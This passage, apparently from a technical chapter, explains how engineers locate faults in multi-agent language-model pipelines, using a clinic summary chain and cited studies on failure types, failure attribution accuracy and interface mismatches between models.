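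*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that earlier principles for scaling agent systems came from tests without a user. It reports a preregistered study of settings in which the user can act as well as the agents, and concludes that the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design. The clinic cannot safely assume that a chain would be more accurate, so the case for using one has to rest on easier repair or lower cost.

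### Finding the model at fault

In the clinic example, the engineer found the fault by reading one line of a log. Real systems have longer logs and less clear-cut failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

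Their human annotators agreed well on these types, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. But this figure comes from only 15 records of agents at work, and a language model alone labelled most of the 1,642 records in the full dataset.

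Knowing where a failure began is more useful for repair than knowing its type. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer real-world questions, for example by searching the web. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling these errors, about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they sometimes had to discuss those labels before they agreed.

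Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and the step responsible. The table shows its accuracy when it also had the right answer to the original question. Software generated most of the systems, and their logs have at most 10 steps each. The last two columns cover a hand-designed system with logs of up to 130 steps.

| How GPT-4o read the log | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
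|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Averaged over all the conditions, including those where the right answer was not given, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step at fault. Different methods achieved these results, since reading the whole log works better for finding the agent, while reading it in pieces works better for finding the step. In the longest logs, every method's accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero.

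All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system, even though they were often wrong about individual failures. An engineer could use them on a few hundred failures to decide which model to replace first.

These percentages probably understate what a current model could do as a judge, because much stronger models have appeared since the study. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a newer method for tracing failures, still describes agent systems as limited in robustness, interpretability and stability.

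GPT-4o could only read the logs, but with a chain of separate models an engineer can correct one stored list, rerun the later steps and see whether the summary comes out right. This is the text equivalent of copying activations from one run into another, and it directly tests whether an error was decisive. DoVer, a tool cited in *MASIF* (2026), automates debugging by this kind of intervention. Such interventions are easiest in a fixed chain like the clinic's. When agents choose their own next steps, one correction can change the rest of the run so much that the engineer can no longer compare the two runs step by step.

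Some failures also have no single cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because its causes can interact. If the diagnosis specialist leaves out a condition and the checker then misses the omission, correcting either would have prevented the error. Zhang and colleagues' rule attributes the failure to the specialist because it acted first, but the checker might be easier to fix.

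### Faults between models that pass their tests

Readable messages show what each model produced but not how. If the writer drops the word "absent" only from long lists, an engineer can see the pattern in the log, but the cause is inside the writer, where circuits overlap as they do in any other small model. The chain doesn't make the writer itself more transparent, though it does help the engineer by giving her fewer parts to search and a narrower task to test.

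A chain can also fail when every model does its own job correctly. Suppose the diagnosis specialist learned to write "diabetes: negative" whenever a letter rules out diabetes, while the writer learned from laboratory reports that "negative" describes a test result. The summary would then report a negative diabetes test that never took place. Both models would pass their own tests, because the fault arises only from the two models using "negative" differently.

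The clinic could prevent this by allowing only "present", "absent" and "unknown". But then the specialist couldn't record that the patient's mother had diabetes, or that the doctor suspects the patient has it and has ordered a test. A looser format would keep these details but leave more room for misunderstanding.

Strict output formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025), a shared code base for testing multi-agent systems, includes an analysis of AgentVerse, in which a model must first use a set format to list the agents it needs. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, badly formatted output caused 53% of the failures on one test and 57% on another, but only about 20% on a third. The team chose this case because its results were unusually poor, so these shares are not typical. Belcak and colleagues hope to remove this kind of fault by training each small model on a single format.

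Cemri and colleagues argue that improving the underlying models won't eliminate all 14 types of failure, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a description of a system's architecture isn't enough to predict which of the 14 it will have. In Kim and colleagues' study, the coordination failure rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where agents had more ways to communicate and so to misunderstand one another.

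Quirke and colleagues claim that improving one specialist doesn't disrupt other domains. This holds for specialists that work side by side. If a router sends legal questions to one model and medical questions to another, retraining the legal model can't change a medical answer. But in a chain, each model's output is the next one's input. A new diagnosis specialist might be more accurate than the old one and still make the summaries worse, because the model that writes them was tuned to the old one's wording. An engineer can test the replacement alone first, but she also has to run the whole chain again to know whether the repair worked.
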